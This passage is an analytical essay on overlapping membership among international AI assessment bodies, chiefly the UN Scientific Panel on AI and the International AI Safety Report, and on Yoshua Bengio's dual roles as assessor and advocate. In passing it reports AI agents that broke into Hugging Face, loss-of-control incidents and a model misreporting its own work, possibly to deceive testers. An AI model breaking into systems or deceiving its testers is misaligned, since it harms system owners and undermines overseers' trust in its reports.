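| Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran, Bernhard Schölkopf | Yes | Yes | | | | |
| Rishi Bommasani, Nuria Oliver, Daniel Privitera, Marietje Schaake | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Maksym Andriushchenko, Fredrik Heintz, Charlotte Stix | Yes | | | Yes | | |
| David Duvenaud | Yes | | | | Yes | |
| Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard, Matthias Samwald | | | Yes | Yes | | |

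Counting the people who have a "Yes" in two columns gives the number of members that those two bodies share:

| Body (members) | UN Panel | EU drafting chairs | EU Scientific Panel | Canadian group | UK board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report (93) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| UN Panel (40) | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EU drafting chairs (13) | | | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| EU Scientific Panel (60) | | | | 1 | 1 |
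| Canadian group (10) | | | | | 1 |
| UK board (7) | | | | | |

Every pair of bodies shares at least one member, but in ten of the 15 pairs the only shared member is Bengio. Of the 204 different people on the six lists, he is the only one who appears on more than two. Without him, the UN Panel would share members only with the Safety Report.

Four members of the UN Panel, or 10%, also contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, where they made up about 4% of contributors. Of the four, only Bengio controlled the report's text. Ludermir and Schölkopf reviewed drafts as senior advisers, and Ravindran gave technical feedback as India's nominee.

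These numbers depend on who counts as a member. The UK government lists Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University among the writers of the 2025 edition, so counting both editions raises the overlap with the UN Panel from four to five. Counting informal reviewers of the 2026 edition would add six members of the EU's Scientific Panel and raise the overlap with that panel from four to ten, although an informal reviewer may have read only a few pages.

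The lists also come from different dates. The drafting chairs finished their work in July 2025, before the UN Panel existed, so the table shows who has served on these bodies over about two years, not that they all served at once.

Counting shared members also misses people who are close to a body without belonging to it. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, is the UN's nominee on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, according to the UK government's list. He could therefore comment on one assessment while his office supported the other, but he would not be counted because he is not a member of the UN Panel.

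### Why agreement might be worth less than it looks

The case for worrying about overlap has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agreement between bodies is extra evidence only to the extent that they judge independently.
2. Bodies that share members judge less independently.
3. The bodies that assess and advise on AI share members.
4. Agreement between them is therefore worth less than the number of bodies suggests.

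Suppose the Safety Report and the UN Panel both conclude that safeguards are falling behind. If the two groups weighed the evidence separately, they would be unlikely to make the same mistake, so their agreement makes the conclusion more credible. But if one person persuaded both groups, a single mistake could explain both conclusions.

Shared members make two bodies less independent because they interpret the evidence the same way in both and have the same sense of which questions matter. This does not necessarily make either body less accurate, since a member who learns of an error in one group can correct it in the other. But agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate checks would be.

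A statistical formula shows how large the loss could be. Suppose *n* bodies each estimate the same quantity, such as the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards. Assume their errors tend to be equally large and any two bodies' errors have correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means knowing one body's error doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means their errors always rise and fall together.

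If the variance of one body's error is σ², the variance of the average of all *n* estimates is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent bodies that would be as informative:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five bodies with *r* = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent bodies. With *r* = 0.1 they count as about 3.6. Adding bodies helps little if the correlation is high, because at *r* = 0.5 any number of them counts as fewer than two.

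The value of 0.5 is an assumption. To measure *r*, a researcher would need many questions that all the bodies had answered and whose correct answers later became clear. The UN Panel has published one report and one brief, so there is no such record yet. The formula also applies to numerical estimates, but most of what these bodies publish is in words.

### Whether one shared chair matters

One shared member among 40 or 93 seems unlikely to make two assessments much less independent. A simple calculation supports this if every member has equal say. Suppose each body's judgement is the unweighted average of its members' views, and each person's error is independent of everyone else's. If the bodies have *a* and *b* members and share *k* of them, the errors in the two bodies' judgements have a correlation of *k*/√(*ab*).

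For the Safety Report and the UN Panel, the correlation is 4/√(93 × 40), or about 0.07, and the two would count as about 1.9 independent bodies. No pair in the table exceeds about 0.14, so on these assumptions shared membership alone produces correlations far below 0.5.

But members do not all have equal influence. If Bengio had a tenth of the influence in each of the two bodies, and the other members split the rest equally, the correlation would rise to about 0.44, and the two bodies would count as about 1.4 independent bodies. His influence would have such a large effect because the errors of the dozens of other members mostly cancel out in the average, while his does not.

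The figure of a tenth is also invented. It may be too low for the Safety Report, where Bengio settles the final wording, though he probably defers to the specialist writers on subjects such as labour markets. It could be too high for the UN Panel, where he shares the chair with Maria Ressa and has no guaranteed final say. He is an ordinary member of the EU's Scientific Panel, and the European Commission names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair. The overlap matters most for questions in Bengio's own field, such as whether people could lose control of advanced AI, because colleagues are most likely to defer to him on those.

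The two assessments also share fewer topics on which they could agree than their titles suggest. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Safety Report partly to complement the UN Panel, so a minister will find a current judgement on bias or environmental impact only from the Panel.

### What bodies share besides people

Two panels with no members in common can still make the same mistake if they read the same papers. This can easily happen because assessments review existing research, and on some questions about AI there is little of it. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN Panel's claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. One of their examples is an estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete to double. Bengio used a similar estimate in his talk to the European Systemic Risk Board. If the tests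 behind such estimates overstate progress, every body that relies on them will overstate it too, however carefully governments choose the members.

One assessment can also become a source for another body's work. Canada's AI safety institute, for example, used the Safety Report as its first research roadmap, according to CIFAR. Shared sources like these are a serious reason to doubt that shared membership is the main problem, because the literature influences every member of a body, while a shared expert is only one member among many. Replacing Bengio on several of these bodies would therefore improve their apparent independence more than their real independence, since his successors would read the same studies. A researcher could test this by comparing the reference lists of two assessments in the same way as their membership lists. Bengio and colleagues already make part of this easier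 by putting an asterisk next to papers that come mainly from AI companies.

Separate bodies can also agree because they are responding to the same events. On 21 September 2026 the UN Panel published its brief on the agents that broke into Hugging Face. On 9 October the EU's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement. Bengio belongs to both panels and had raised self-improvement in his briefings, so he may have influenced the agenda. But the EU panel's job is to alert regulators to systemic risks, so it would have had reason to meet after that summer's incidents even if he had not been a member.

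Experts may also have similar training or come from the same few institutions. In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2016), Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues traced where the more than 200 people who wrote the IPCC's 2014 assessment of ways to limit climate change had studied and worked, and mapped which of them had written papers together. American and British institutions dominated the authors' training, and a small number of authors wrote together regularly. The researchers concluded that recruiting authors from more countries may widen the range of viewpoints less than people had thought.

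The same question applies to the UN Panel. Its members come from 37 countries, and the UN lists only two as Americans, yet eight of the 40 biographies mention a post at a university in the United States. Heidari, the member from Iran, teaches in Pittsburgh, and the members from Senegal and Latvia both teach at Princeton. Nationality is therefore a poor measure of how many research communities a panel draws on. These members do not necessarily think alike, though, and someone who grew up in Senegal may well notice problems that an American colleague would miss.

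A count of shared members misses the links between bodies whose members come from the same institutions. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, counts ten of its affiliates among the 60 members of the EU's Scientific Panel. Schölkopf of the UN Panel and Oliver, one of the EU drafting chairs, helped found the network. The University of Cambridge reports that three current and two former members of a single research centre also joined the EU's panel. Liming Zhu, who advised Bengio and colleagues as Australia's nominee, and Qinghua Lu of the UN Panel both work at the Australian research agency CSIRO.

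### Whose priorities the UN Panel's report reflects

Tucker and colleagues make a more specific complaint, that the UN Panel's first report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives much less attention to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. These emphases, they write, "mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members". They object that the Panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether a subject is prominent because it matters most or because of who served on the Panel. They do not name the prominent members or question their integrity.

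The report's central warning about safeguards is close to what Bengio has argued elsewhere, but there are at least two explanations for this. He and like-minded colleagues may have steered the report toward their own concerns, or the other members may have come to share those concerns after looking at the evidence. The report also covers human rights and child safety, which are not his specialities. Of the 40 members, 36 had no listed role in the 2026 Safety Report, so he could not have relied on a majority drawn from that report's contributors.

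Bengio told the General Assembly that any member could attend any working group's meetings. That gave members a chance to resist a slant, although a specialist in medical AI might still hesitate to challenge him on loss of control. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its method for setting priorities and summaries of its meetings. These would let outsiders check whether the emphasis on catastrophic risk was present from the first meeting or emerged after members had argued about it.

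### Whether appointments lead to more appointments

The same names may recur partly because each appointment makes the next more likely. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists get more credit than lesser-known colleagues for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Kahl suggests that something similar may happen with advisory posts. He notes that the British government cited Bengio's seat on a UN advisory board as one of his credentials when it chose him to chair the Safety Report.

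The order of events fits the idea. Bengio joined the British taskforce's board in September 2023 and became chair of the Safety Report two months later. The EU, Canada, the Alignment Project and the UN then gave him posts within about a year and a half. The AI Security Institute also lists him on its own advisory board, which is separate from the Alignment Project's.

In a second example, four of the 13 people who drafted the Code now sit on the EU's Scientific Panel, and the Commission was responsible for both selections. Officials may have preferred people they had already worked with. But these experts had also spent ten months working out how to regulate general-purpose models, which made them strong candidates for a panel on that subject, so the Commission might have chosen them even without knowing them.

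Kahl calls the idea speculative. Several institutions may each have decided independently that Bengio was the best person available, or the later ones may have relied on the earlier ones' choices, and he points out that outsiders cannot tell which happened. If they did rely on earlier choices, the argument about independence also applies to the appointments, and six appointments are weaker evidence of a person's suitability than they seem.

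The UN Panel's membership is some evidence against a strong Matthew effect. The UN had more than 2,600 applicants and could have filled many of the 40 places with people who had worked on the Safety Report, but it chose only four who had worked on the 2026 edition. Its limits on nationality and affiliation probably helped by forcing the selectors to look beyond the best-known institutions. For Bengio, the selectors' notes would be more informative than the order of his appointments, since they might show whether officials cited his earlier posts or his research.

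## Where assessment ends and advocacy begins

The overlap between expert bodies matters more because some of their members take sides on policy. Bengio often does so in public, and Ressa did so before she joined the UN Panel. Whether this conflicts with the rule against prescribing policy depends on where assessment ends, and experts disagree about where that is.

### Pielke's four roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. gave the best-known answer in *The Honest Broker* (2007), which describes four roles an expert can take toward a decision. The table applies them to a minister's decision on whether a bill should require tests before companies release an AI model.

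| Role | What the expert does | What the minister gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes research and stays out of the decision | A paper on how models behave in tests |
| Science arbiter | Answers the factual questions that officials ask | An estimate of how often tests miss dangerous behaviour |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one option or a few | Advice to require outside tests |
| Honest broker | Sets out the options and may add new ones | A comparison of outside tests, company tests and monitoring after release |

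The advocate tries to narrow the minister's choices, ideally to one, while the broker widens them, or at least makes them clearer, and leaves the decision to the minister. Pielke thought committees with varied members were better placed to act as brokers than individuals, who tend to know and like some options more than others.

He also thought that the right role depends on the problem, and contrasted a town in the path of a tornado with a town arguing about abortion. Residents who all want to survive mainly need to know where the storm is heading, so an arbiter can more or less settle what they should do. Research would not settle the argument about abortion, because the residents want different things. Disputes about AI involve both kinds of problem. Hardly anyone wants AI agents to break into other people's computers, but governments disagree about how much economic growth or national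 advantage they would give up to prevent it.

Pielke considered advocacy a normal part of democracy, but he objected to "stealth issue advocacy", in which an expert claims to report the science while using it to advance a policy. A scientist who tells MPs that the evidence leaves them no choice but to pass a licensing law is doing this, because evidence about what models do cannot establish how much cost to companies is acceptable. Opponents of the law then have to attack the science to defend their position, which turns a disagreement about values into one about facts.

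The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political", which resembles the arbiter's role. At the report's launch in July 2026, Ressa described a role closer to the broker's. According to the United Nations transcript, she told journalists that the members give "the evidence and the options" and that the report lays out the levers governments have. At the same event, Bengio spoke of "laying out the facts that scientists can observe". Both descriptions fit the rule against prescribing policy, but a government that expects options may be disappointed if it gets only facts.

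### Classifying a single statement

Pielke's roles describe people, and one person can change roles within a conversation. To classify a single statement, it helps to ask what a listener would have to believe in order to accept it. Take three claims:

- Tests before release miss some dangerous behaviour.
- Compulsory outside tests would catch more of it than companies' own tests do.
- Parliament should make outside tests compulsory.

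The first two statements are assessment, even though the second is about a policy. A minister who dislikes regulation could accept both and still vote against the bill. The third is advocacy because accepting it also requires believing that the extra safety is worth the cost.

Words such as "inadequate", "unprepared" and "too high" are harder to classify as assessment or advocacy. Calling tests inadequate combines a factual claim about how much they miss with a judgment about how much anyone should tolerate. In the press release for the July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted co-chair Ressa as saying that the risks, including those "to our species", were "too high". She did not urge a particular policy, but by Pielke's test the remark leans toward advocacy because it counts against carrying on as before.

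### Rudner and Douglas on how much evidence is enough

Some philosophers doubt that even the first kind of claim is free of values. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists make ethical judgements in the course of doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so to accept one is to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Rudner's example was that people should demand more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

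A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *M* the cost of dismissing a true warning and *F* the cost of accepting a false one. Accepting the warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and dismissing it has an expected cost of *pM*. Accepting is cheaper if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If dismissing a true warning would do nine times as much harm as accepting a false one, the threshold for accepting a warning is a probability of 0.1, and if the harms are reversed, it is 0.9. Two experts who both put the probability at 0.3 could therefore disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient without disagreeing about any of the research.

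The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability of 0.3 and let the decision-maker judge how serious each possible error would be. The rule against prescribing policy requires something close to this from an assessment. Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports 0.3 accepts that 0.3 is the right figure, and so must still judge whether the evidence is good enough.

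With AI, a more practical obstacle is that the figure may not exist. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) report in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the UN Panel's members, in their September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that "no reliable estimate" of the likelihood of outcomes such as human extinction was available. Without a number, the members have to use words such as "plausible", and readers cannot tell exactly how much evidence the members required before using them.

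In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument by showing that scientists face the same problem well before they reach a conclusion. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, for instance, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours leads to more false alarms, while leaving them out means missing more real dangers. AI researchers make a similar choice when they decide whether a model that misreported its own work was deceiving its testers or had just made an error.

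In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but must not replace evidence. A researcher who thinks missing a danger would be terrible may warn of it on weaker evidence than a colleague would, but must not treat how bad it would be as a reason to believe it is real.

With that limit, assessment remains distinct from advocacy, even though assessors have values too. They can say how much evidence they required and stop before choosing a policy. Accepting a finding still leaves most of the policy question open. In July, Guterres said the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand" and urged leaders to act together without delay. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council almost the same thing: "you cannot govern technology you do not understand".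 But he concluded that the UN should avoid "establishing a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

### The co-chairs' message with the July report

Bengio and Ressa released a joint message on the day the UN Panel's first report came out. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes them as writing that the race for competitive advantage is "leading the world into risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated". They also wrote that AI was becoming "a weapon and a tool of domination" and that the sovereignty of most nations was at stake.

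These passages are warnings, not advocacy in the strict sense, because they do not propose a law or treaty. They are still stronger than would be acceptable in most assessments. "Grossly underestimated" is a factual claim, but it is hard to support for the worst outcomes if nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely they are.

It is unclear whether the two co-chairs were writing in a private or an official capacity. In its release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called the text "a personal message from the Panel's Co-Chairs", which describes it as both. The Panel hosts the message on the same web page as the report, under a title that gives both names but omits the word "personal". Media Rights Agenda correctly attributed the message's warnings to the co-chairs, but presented them before the report's findings.

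### Three days in September 2026

On 21 September, the day the Panel published its brief, Bengio spoke as co-chair at an event in New York. The Straits Times carried the AFP's account as *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. He distinguished what scientists know about AI's risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree, and warned that "someone else can also shout very loudly". Joëlle Barral, the panel member from Google DeepMind, said that investing in fear was "not that helpful", and Ressa did not want the debate to become an ideology. Bengio's distinction is about how to read evidence, so it is one of his easiest statements to classify as assessment.

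The brief is a harder case. Tucker and colleagues complain that the members chose an incident involving AI agents, read it as a loss of control, and so made corporate negligence look like a technical mystery. They also object to the brief's language. The members explained that words like "cheat" and "try" were shorthand and did not imply humanlike minds, but later wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of going unrewarded in order to benefit the group.

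These are fair questions about framing, since a reader who pictures a scheming machine will look for different remedies from one who pictures a careless company. But in its release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the "immediate lesson" was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, which is close to the critics' reading. It then said the graver concern was that training might lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Tucker and colleagues' framing isn't neutral either, since they call the incident corporate misbehaviour and regard legal liability as sufficient grounds for action.

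The UN's own news service went further than the members had. Its article, which appears in Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), turned a finding about weak safeguards into a demand for stronger ones. The demand had some basis in the release, which quoted one member, Qinghua Lu, as saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", but the Panel as a whole had only reviewed approaches already in use in other industries.

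Bengio addressed the Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting France had convened. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that "the dangers are real and imminent", although he acknowledged that the future "remains uncertain and debated". He wanted developers to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy, and to report all security incidents. He said that frontier AI should require a licence, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do, and that liability insurance should be compulsory. He added that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm.

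Stanciuc (2026) began *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* by reporting that Bengio wanted licences for frontier AI "in areas like medicine, aviation, and nuclear energy". That would be a much narrower policy than the one he proposed. He had named those industries as models for how to license AI, as she made clear later in the article.

The speech is advocacy by any definition, and Bengio was open about that. Liability shows the difference from assessment most clearly, because the Panel's brief had covered it two days earlier. The members described civil liability as one established way to make companies bear the costs of unsafe activity, then listed its difficulties, including proving causation and handling losses too large for one firm to pay. A government could read that passage and decide against new liability rules, whereas Bengio told the Council that insurance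 "should be required".

He did not disguise his advocacy of licensing as a finding of the Panel. He had called for licences since at least 2023 and had supported Canada's Bill C-27, years before the Panel existed. But he did not tell the Council in what capacity he was speaking. His text mentions neither the Panel nor the Safety Report, though Stanciuc and The Indian Express both identified him as the Panel's co-chair. When he briefed the Council a year earlier, the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025) instead identified him as chair of the Safety Report.

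Bengio can separate his roles. In an interview for the launch of the 2026 Safety Report, he said that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* noted that he was speaking then as a researcher, not as the report's chair. A similar clarification would have been easy to add at the start of the Security Council speech.

### Public letters

Bengio also signed several public letters while he chaired the Safety Report. In August 2024, as his team worked on the first full edition, he and three other academics wrote in support of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. In September 2025 he signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Ressa, who had not yet joined the Panel, signed it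 too and announced it at the UN.

In October 2025, the month of the first Key Update, he signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely.

All three letters call for a specific policy, so signing them was advocacy. People sign such letters as individuals, and none of the letters was written on behalf of the Safety Report. Bengio may also have had reservations that his signature could not express.

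The *Statement on Superintelligence* raises a further problem, because its condition for lifting the ban is a scientific consensus. Governments that adopted such a ban would need someone to tell them whether scientists had reached that consensus. Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel, whose mandate includes documenting scientific consensus on AI. He could then have to judge whether scientists had met the condition for lifting a ban he had asked for. Supporting a licensing law does not create this problem, since a regulator would decide who gets a licence.

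### The case against dual roles

Critics could argue that an assessment influences governments because they see it as neutral. When its chair campaigns for a policy, people attribute the policy to the assessment. Opponents of the policy then trust the assessment less, and they are often the people it is most important to persuade.

Bengio accepts much of the first step. At the July launch, he said that making recommendations would "pollute" the Panel's ability to provide evidence. Yet governments have repeatedly chosen him despite his well-known views. The UK appointed him eight months after he signed the letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and the General Assembly appointed him after all three letters above. Haas's work suggests that expertise and prestige also give experts influence. These governments seem to have wanted a neutral text, and they were willing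 to accept a chair with opinions. But their approval is poor evidence of how a hostile government will react.

The second step has better evidence. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects the Panel's definition of AI to Bengio's campaigning about existential risk. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working toward "human-defined objectives". The Panel's July report describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and doesn't mention who sets their objectives. Salvaggio thinks Bengio's outlook "is present in this definition" and hides the people who build the systems. Tucker and colleagues make a similar but smaller connection by linking to a post on Bengio's personal blog when they warn readers of the Panel's brief against attributing human actions such as lying to AI.

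Salvaggio's own comparison weakens his case, however. The OECD removed "human-defined" in November 2023, almost two years before the General Assembly created the Panel. The Panel went further and dropped objectives altogether, but its members may have just continued a trend or wanted a simpler sentence. The Panel also writes in the same report that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions", which puts the responsibility back on people. His article is therefore weak evidence that the chair put personal views into the assessment, although it is good evidence that a critic will attribute a chair's views to one.

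This kind of attribution would continue even if Bengio stopped campaigning. In its headline about the brief, UN News credited the Panel with a call for action that its members had not made, and the headline did not concern anything Bengio had campaigned for.

The third step, that opponents lose trust, is the one that researchers can test most directly.

### Experiments on advocacy and credibility

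In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher, Myers and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. Each participant saw one of six versions. In three, the scientist described a research finding, explained the risks of climate change, or discussed the pros and cons of different policies. In the other three, he urged action in general, called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, or called for more nuclear power stations.

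Participants rated the scientist about equally credible in five of the six versions, and less credible only when he advocated nuclear power. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the versions. Advocating carbon limits did not lower his credibility, so the particular policy seems to have mattered more than the act of advocating one. The experiment therefore does not show whether a call to license AI would lower a scientist's credibility. Participants also read a single post from someone they had never heard of, whereas officials have followed Bengio's views for years.

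Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, found much clearer harm. Zhang surveyed more than 4,000 Americans and told a randomly chosen group of them that the scientific journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. Donald Trump's supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted Nature much less and requested its articles on COVID vaccines considerably less often when offered them. They also lost some trust in scientists in general. Biden's supporters trusted the journal slightly more, but most of the changes among them were too small to distinguish from chance. The endorsement did little to change what people thought of either candidate.

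Zhang's result supports the critics because the damage was concentrated among opponents and spread from a political statement to unrelated scientific information. But endorsing a candidate is more partisan than proposing a licence, and Nature's editors spoke for the journal, while Bengio did not claim to speak for the Panel. A closer comparison would be an editor who endorsed Biden in a personal letter.

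Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) come nearer to that case in *Politicized Scientists*. They showed Americans invented profiles of academics who posted political messages on Twitter. Participants found politically neutral academics the most credible. The more strongly an academic leaned left or right, the less credible participants found both the person and the research, especially when participants held opposing politics. Here individuals lost credibility for their own political statements, but the statements signalled party allegiance and not just support for one measure.

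Surveys suggest that many people do not object to advocacy in principle. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 72,000 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Some 52% thought scientists should be more involved in policymaking, and only 23% thought they should not actively advocate particular policies. But people may approve of advocacy in general and still think less of a scientist who advocates something they dislike, as participants in Kotcher and colleagues' experiment may have done with nuclear power.

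None of these studies focused on AI experts, and all of them measured the public's reactions, whereas the assessments are written mainly for governments. Officials may care less than the public about a scientist's opinions because they have staff who can read the report, or more because they have a policy to defend. Researchers could test this by giving officials from several countries the same passage from a Panel report, telling half of them about Bengio's call for licensing, and comparing how much each group trusted the passage. If learning about the call reduced trust only among opponents of licensing, that would support the case against dual roles.

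Events so far do not settle the matter. In February 2026, before the Panel had written anything, the US government complained about how the UN had chosen the members. The day before Bengio spoke to the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Bengio's speech cannot have caused either reaction, though it may have confirmed what American officials already suspected.

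Some of the Panel's critics also want more accountability for companies. Salvaggio argues that warnings about existential risk are free advertising for AI companies because they make the products seem powerful. Tucker and colleagues want companies held legally liable. These critics would probably agree with much of what Bengio told the Council about insurance and independent scrutiny, but they distrust the Panel's emphasis. They disagree with him about which dangers are most important, and would still disagree if he kept quiet about policy.

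### A duty to speak

The opposing argument is that an expert who sees a grave danger has a duty to say so, even if it damages their reputation for neutrality. A doctor who noticed that a medicine was poisoning patients would be wrong to publish a paper and wait. Bengio told the Security Council that the situation was like a car speeding into dense fog with his children and grandson beside him. If that comparison is accurate, holding back from advocacy could be a serious failing.

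In 1989, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that researchers face a "double ethical bind." As scientists, they should tell the public all their doubts and caveats, but as human beings they also want to prevent harm, which requires getting attention that caveats don't attract. He hoped that scientists could be both honest and effective.

Rudner's reasoning partly supports the duty. If a disaster would be bad enough, it can be right to warn about it even when it is unlikely. Failing to warn can also mislead, because a minister who hears a chair speak calmly about loss of control may assume that the chair is not worried. However, the chair also has to weigh the harm a warning could do. If it made hostile governments ignore the assessment, it might leave the world less prepared.

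The duty to warn also does not cover the remedies Bengio proposed in his Security Council speech. His knowledge of how AI agents behave qualifies him to say that they are dangerous, but it does not make him an authority on whether licences work better than fines or whether insurers could price the risk. Someone who thinks he had to warn the Council could still think he should have left the remedies to others. He made a similar point in July, when he told journalists that "there are others who do" make recommendations and mentioned a speech by Prime Minister Carney.

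Defenders can reply that a warning without a remedy is easy to ignore, and that few of those others would get the same hearing. That may be true, but Bengio gets a hearing partly because of the posts he holds. Stepping down from an assessment would free him to campaign, but the assessment would lose one of the people best able to explain it. If he stays, he can say at the start of each speech that he is giving his own view, and the assessments can set rules on who may speak for them, as the IPCC has done.

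## Conflicts of interest, conflicts of role and the rules that govern them

A strong opinion about policy (such as Bengio's call at the Security Council for licences), a second post and a research grant are different problems. People sometimes call all three conflicts of interest, but a rule that solves one may do nothing about the others.

### Interests, roles and opinions

Suppose the members of an assessment have to judge how well pre-release tests of AI models work. A member who owns shares in a testing company has a conflict of interest, because she would make money from a favorable finding. A member who advises a government testing institute without pay has a conflict of roles. He gains nothing himself, but his role at the institute is to help it succeed, while his role in the assessment requires him to say so if the institute's tests are poor. A member who has argued for years that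 such tests are useless, and has no money or post at stake, has a strong view but neither kind of conflict.

A shareholder can sell her shares, and an adviser who holds more than one post can give one up. Nobody can make a sceptic give up her opinion, but whoever appoints the members can add someone who disagrees with her.

The IPCC (2024) explicitly distinguishes interests from opinions in its current policy. It defines a conflict of interest as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or create an unfair advantage for any person or organisation. It calls strong opinions "bias" and tells those who select authors to balance them. A view that someone believes to be correct, but does not stand to gain from personally, "is not a conflict of interest".

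The IPCC policy is less clear about roles. Its definition of a conflict includes professional interests, which would cover many second posts. But the next paragraph says that a conflict exists where someone could secure "a direct and material gain" from what a report concludes. The unpaid adviser in the example meets only the broader definition. The IPCC deals with some of these cases separately. Authors should avoid being in a position to approve, on behalf of a government, a text they helped to write, and the disclosure form covers official functions in government agencies, paid or unpaid.

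Much of this follows the US National Academies' policy, which Pielke (2010) quoted at length. That policy also defines a conflict as "something more than individual bias" and requires an interest, usually financial, that the work could directly affect.

By these standards, Bengio's support for licensing is not a conflict of interest. His co-presidency of LawZero is closer to one, since the IPCC lists seats on non-profit boards among the interests that people may need to disclose. LawZero researches safer kinds of AI, so it might raise money more easily if the UN Panel found current training methods unsafe. But most researchers benefit when their subject looks important, and a panel that excluded all of them would have few experts left. The UN Panel does name LawZero in his biography.

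Some ties fall outside all of these categories. An author from Brazil who finds a Brazilian official's comments especially persuasive, for example, has nothing to declare on a form. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias a report, based on their analysis of government comments on a recent IPCC summary.

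### The InterAcademy review of the IPCC

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy after a 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. People had asked whether the IPCC's chair should advise energy companies and sit on their boards, and whether authors should review their own work. The reviewers said they had not investigated these claims, which were beyond their remit, but they thought that a body presenting expert judgements on such important matters had to pay special attention to independence (quoted on Curry's blog, 2011).

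The council recommended a "rigorous conflict of interest policy" for everyone directly involved in preparing reports, according to a task group's proposal (IPCC, 2018). A background paper (IPCC, 2018) explains that the council wanted the policy to cover leaders, authors, review editors and technical staff without overburdening volunteers. The council also recommended limiting each chair to one assessment and setting guidelines on who could speak for the IPCC.

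Governments adopted the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. Candidates for leadership posts and prospective authors now fill in a disclosure form before they start and update it every year. A committee of the IPCC's own elected leaders and two legal experts from UN agencies reviews the leaders' forms. For instance, someone with a conflict can resolve it by selling an investment or recusing themselves from the relevant discussion or decision. A candidate for a leadership post who cannot resolve a conflict is not allowed to stand. An author who cannot resolve one can stay in exceptional cases if their contribution is unique, but the committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception. The forms are confidential.

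The IPCC's (2016) review of the policy's first years shows that the difficult cases were mostly about roles. In 2013 the committee advised its members to distance themselves from their work as government delegates at the UN climate talks. It also recommended that the secretariat seat the IPCC's leaders away from their national delegations when governments approved a report. In 2014 the committee decided that a co-chair who represented her government at the climate talks had no conflict of interest, but advised her to keep her distance from national negotiations on topics she handled as co-chair.

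The review also records a recommendation that the IPCC's top leaders should not take advisory roles in other bodies. Such a rule would force Bengio to give up several of his posts. But Jim Skea advised British public bodies while he was a co-chair, so the IPCC evidently did not enforce the recommendation as a ban. Under its current policy, the IPCC asks people to disclose such posts.

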